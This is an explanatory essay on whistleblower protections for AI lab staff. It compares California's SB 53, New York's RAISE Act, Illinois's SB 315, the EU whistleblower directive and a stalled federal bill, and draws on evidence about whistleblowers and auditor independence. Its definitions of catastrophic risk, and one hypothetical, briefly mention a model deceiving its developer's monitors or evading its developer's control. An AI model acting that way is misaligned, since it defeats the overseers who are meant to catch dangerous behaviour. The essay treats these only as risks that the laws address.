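After vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

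The new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or damage, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

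The employee can be mistaken, but she needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules on safety and transparency or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

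- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not count. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but its whistleblower rules also cover dangers from those companies' smaller general-purpose models.

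Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside assessors are not on the list, so the law would not clearly protect conversations with METR like those that preceded Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI. It also doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

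Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. This channel resembles the one Anthropic had already set up and has the same weakness, which is that an executive can still run the investigation.

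Outsiders may find it hard to judge companies' internal reporting channels. AIWI found in December 2025 that four of six major AI companies had not published their whistleblowing policies. SB 53 makes companies tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't make them publish their internal procedures.

### Burden of proof and remedies in California

Suppose an AI lab dismisses a risk assessor three weeks after she reports a danger, saying she mishandled documents. If she sues under SB 53, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It might show, for example, that it had dismissed other people for the same mistake.

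This rule is useful because the employer usually holds most of the evidence. If the lab's records are missing or ambiguous, the lab is more likely to lose.

If the assessor wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other staff, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. A judge could therefore put her back in her job within weeks, although the lab could still dismiss her for an unrelated reason.

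Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes SB 53's secure channel, its protection for internal reports and its duty to tell staff about their rights. Winshell's word "illusion" seems too strong for the people the law covers, because the temporary order and the burden of proof give them real advantages, but it is more accurate for everyone else at the company.

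### An assessor and an engineer

In a hypothetical example, a large AI lab in San Francisco employs an assessor, who tests whether models can help make weapons, and an engineer, who builds software to store training data. They both learn about two problems.

An employee at an AI lab might want to report two problems. The first is that a manager has switched off the software that monitors how staff use the lab's models, although the lab's published safety framework promises to keep it running. The second is that the lab plans to release a new model that sometimes gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and nothing in the framework prevents the release.

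| | The lab breaks its published framework | The lab follows its framework, but the model seems catastrophically dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 if she has reasonable cause for her belief |
| Engineer | Protected by California's general whistleblower law | Probably not protected |

The engineer has some protection in the first case because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, and any employee can report the violation under section 1102.5. SB 53 explicitly preserves this right. But a lab can reduce what she could report by promising less, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

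In the second case she knows exactly what the assessor knows, but her job is different. She could pass the information on and let the assessor report it, but she would have to trust the assessor to keep her name out of it, and SB 53 would not protect her if the lab found out.

Many jobs are harder to classify. A security engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies, since their theft can lead to a critical safety incident. A researcher who trains models and notices one deceiving its monitors may not be "responsible" for that risk. It is unconfirmed whether any court has interpreted the phrase, so she would have to guess whether she was protected before she spoke. A simpler rule would protect anyone who learned about the danger through their work.

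### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, the original protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removed that section. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* concerns retaliation.

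AI staff in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, which also covers former employees and many contractors. This could leave the engineer better off there than in San Francisco, because she could report a release that is dangerous but legal. However, New York's AI law does not require developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

Illinois's law is closer to California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They use California's definition of a covered employee and require a similar anonymous reporting channel, but they cover only dangers from frontier models, not from a company's smaller models.

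The bigger difference is in enforcement. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leaves out California's rules on legal fees, burden of proof and temporary orders. It gives individuals no right to sue, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation. A dismissed assessor would probably have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 315 leaves in place.

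SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports that employees make "under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Another exemption may well cover the reports, but legislators should correct the section number before anyone has to rely on the exemption for whistleblower reports.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, which is roughly true of what developers must publish but not of what happens to employees after a developer dismisses them.

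### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety and transparency rules, including its own framework. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may make her read this material on its premises and restrict her notes.

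Her report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess whether the developer has given its senior safety staff enough power to do their jobs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version.

Under SB 315, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, and SB 315 has no equivalent of the back-checks used in the Gujarat trial.

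Under the Act, the auditor assesses whether a lab has followed the rules and its own framework, not whether a model was safe enough to release. Still, a lab would find it harder to hide a switched-off monitor from an auditor with a legal right to the records than from an assessor it had invited.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act itself, and under the Act's timetable this protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, a person who reported on an AI system might still have been protected if the report concerned another law the directive covered, such as one on product safety or privacy.

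The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff who learned of a breach through work, whatever their role. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report to their employer or directly to a public authority, which normally has three months to tell them what it has done.

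They can also go public in some cases, such as when nobody acts on an earlier report in time or the public is in imminent danger. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted AI companies to promise something similar. If an employer later harms someone who made a protected report, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer shows that it had another good reason.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law and acts that defeat the purpose of that law. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could often describe a serious danger as a breach. But those requirements are broad, and she may need a lawyer to work out whether they apply. National courts apply the directive through their own countries' laws, and it is much less clear that a researcher employed in San Francisco could rely on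 those laws.

### The federal bill and possible successors

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Republican Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect staff who report security failures, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer in San Francisco could therefore report the nerve-agent problem with legal protection.

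Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says the bill would let employees take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could win their jobs back with double back pay. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley chairs that committee, but the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions controls the bill.

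As of June 2026, Legisletter listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might soon introduce a wider AI safety bill. Whether that bill protects whistleblowers is unconfirmed.

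Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals in October show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing something like Grassley's bill, safety staff in California would lose their best protection.

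| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Covers a legal but dangerous practice? | What someone who suffers retaliation can seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | A lawsuit, a temporary court order and legal fees |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody | No, though the state's general law does | Only what the general law offers |
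| Illinois SB 315 | Whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027 and audits a year later | The same kinds of staff as in California | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably only what the general law offers |
| EU directive and AI Act | Applied together since August 2026 | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU law | Remedies under national law, with retaliation presumed |
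| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | AI workers, if it passes | Yes | The job back and double back pay |

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Nobody yet has enough cases from AI companies to say how well these laws work. California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on reports by covered employees, starting in January 2027. In the meantime, researchers have to look to other industries for evidence.

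For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent up to three hours on each, mostly reading interviews and news reports.

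At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and the evidence on three others was unclear, so the rate was between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common kind (27% to 37%). Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the group, so the 0.3 chance of dismissal that the invented auditor started with looks about right, or slightly high. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged around half of the careers but helped at least five.

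Only four people (13%) tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think the low figure has two likely causes. Reporters and readers remember a whistleblower with a name and a face, so anonymous ones rarely become famous. Many whistleblowers were also under severe stress, which may have stopped them from planning carefully.

The same bias towards famous cases affects the figure for retaliation, though it's hard to say in which direction. Dismissals attract more attention, which would push the figure up. But subtler retaliation, such as a manager no longer promoting someone who complained, is less likely to appear on Wikipedia, which would push it down. The sample also leaves out people who kept quiet and those whose reports achieved nothing. Even if the 30 had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage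 points either way.

The study is more useful on why people hesitate to report. At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. Such doubt seems to deter people about as often as fear of retaliation does. A law against retaliation addresses only the chance of retaliation and the loss it would cause, so it will do little for an employee who thinks the attorney general's office would not understand her report.

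Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Most of those who went outside may therefore have first given their employers a chance to fix the problem, or at least to identify who had reported it.

### How often retaliation claims succeed

A right to sue helps an employee only if she has a reasonable chance of winning. The law professor Richard Moberly studied whistleblower claims from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Investigators at the Department of Labor found for the employee in 3.6% of the cases they decided, and judges did so in 6.5% of the appeals. These figures leave out settlements, in which employees often get something, and some of the claims were no doubt weak.

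Employees won few Sarbanes-Oxley cases even though the Act's burden of proof favours them and is much the same as SB 53's. Moberly found that officials often read the Act narrowly and rejected claims before the burden of proof could help, for instance because the law did not cover the employee or the kind of wrongdoing she had reported. SB 53 also defines covered employees and catastrophic risk narrowly, so AI companies can argue for rejecting claims on the same grounds.

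Even if winning repaid every dollar she lost, the hypothetical auditor who reports to a finance chief would need to believe she had more than a 58% chance of winning before she spoke up. Moberly's figures are old and concern a different law, but they give her little reason to be that confident.

Even strong cases can take years, which may discourage staff from reporting problems. In 2012 the bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour, holding that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The appeals court threw out the verdict again on other grounds in February 2025, 13 years after he lost his job.

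### Would rewards help?

Someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, if the penalties are large enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in healthcare, where the government often pays for such information, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

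Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers rewards at a higher percentage than the SEC does, because AI staff may be giving up very lucrative careers. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers they studied seemed to have moral motives, and eight had financial ones. But only four used a procedure that could have paid them, so the study cannot show how many others would have come forward for money.

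Beri and Baker consider two objections to rewards. The first is that rewards attract false reports, but these do little harm if investigators reject them. Screening reports requires staff, and the SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid 47 people. The second is that rewards may weaken people's moral reasons for speaking, and the experimental evidence on this conflicts. They also point out that a reward must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise the company and the whistleblower could arrange a violation and split the profit, much like the engineer and the worker in Tirole's workshop.

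None of the three state AI laws offers a reward, and their penalties are too low to fund an adequate one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the hypothetical auditor received 30% of that, p × B would rise to $220,000 (0.4 × $550,000), still below the $240,000 she expects to lose. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations, so 15% would be enough there, but only if her employer had already broken the law.

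### The inspectors general: illegal dismissals without reinstatement

The American government has internal auditors, called inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and misconduct in federal agencies. The president appoints those at the largest agencies and can remove them, but he must notify both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 he has also had to give detailed reasons specific to each case.

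On 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately. It cited "changing priorities" and gave Congress no advance notice. Those dismissed included the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office had audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, found that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. A court normally grants a temporary reinstatement order only to prevent harm that it could not repair later, and she was not convinced they had shown such harm. She also pointed out that Trump could send Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them all again 30 days later.

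In December 2025, the Supreme Court heard a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, about whether Congress can limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. It is unconfirmed how that decision affected inspectors general, or whether any of the eight has since been awarded back pay or a job.

The ruling took eight months, but an inspector general's successor can drop an investigation on the first day. Back pay would compensate the inspectors for their lost salaries, but the public would still not learn what they might have found. Similarly, an AI lab could release several models before a dismissed safety researcher won her case.

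If Trump had given the 30-day notice, the inspectors could have finished urgent reports, and members of Congress could have asked why he wanted them gone. But the law did not explicitly void a dismissal made without notice, so he gained more by ignoring the rule than by following it.

Under SB 53, a California judge must consider the effect on other employees and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The assessor would therefore have a better chance of getting her job back quickly than the inspectors general had. But her managers might still cut off her access to the models she had been testing.

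### Should anyone be able to remove an auditor?

Making auditors impossible to dismiss would leave them accountable to nobody. An auditor might be lazy, out of date or hostile to the company. She might object to every release, since people would blame her for a disaster but not for a delay. Someone has to be able to replace her, and few executives would share secrets with someone they could never remove.

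There is also a democratic argument for letting the president dismiss inspectors general. Voters elect him to run the government, and on this view they cannot hold him responsible for officials he cannot dismiss. The argument has some force even for auditors, because they can end careers and stop programmes. It is much weaker for an AI company, because the public cannot vote its chief executive in or out.

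The objection is a good reason to let someone remove an auditor, but not to give that power to the people she is investigating. Under European privacy law, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, whom they may not dismiss or penalise for doing the job, though they can still replace one who is incompetent. It is often hard to tell whether an officer was dismissed for incompetence or for doing the job, so it matters who decides.

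An AI lab's head of internal audit could have a fixed term of perhaps five years. The audit committee could remove her earlier only for a stated reason and after hearing her side, and she would keep her access and pay until it decided. Any other dismissal would have no effect. A second team could repeat some of her work, so that the committee would not have to rely on executives unhappy with her findings for evidence of any incompetence.

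This would protect only one person, and she would still learn most of what she knew from colleagues without such a contract. It would also fail at Meta or SpaceX if the founder replaced the committee first, so a regulator would also have to approve her dismissal at those companies.
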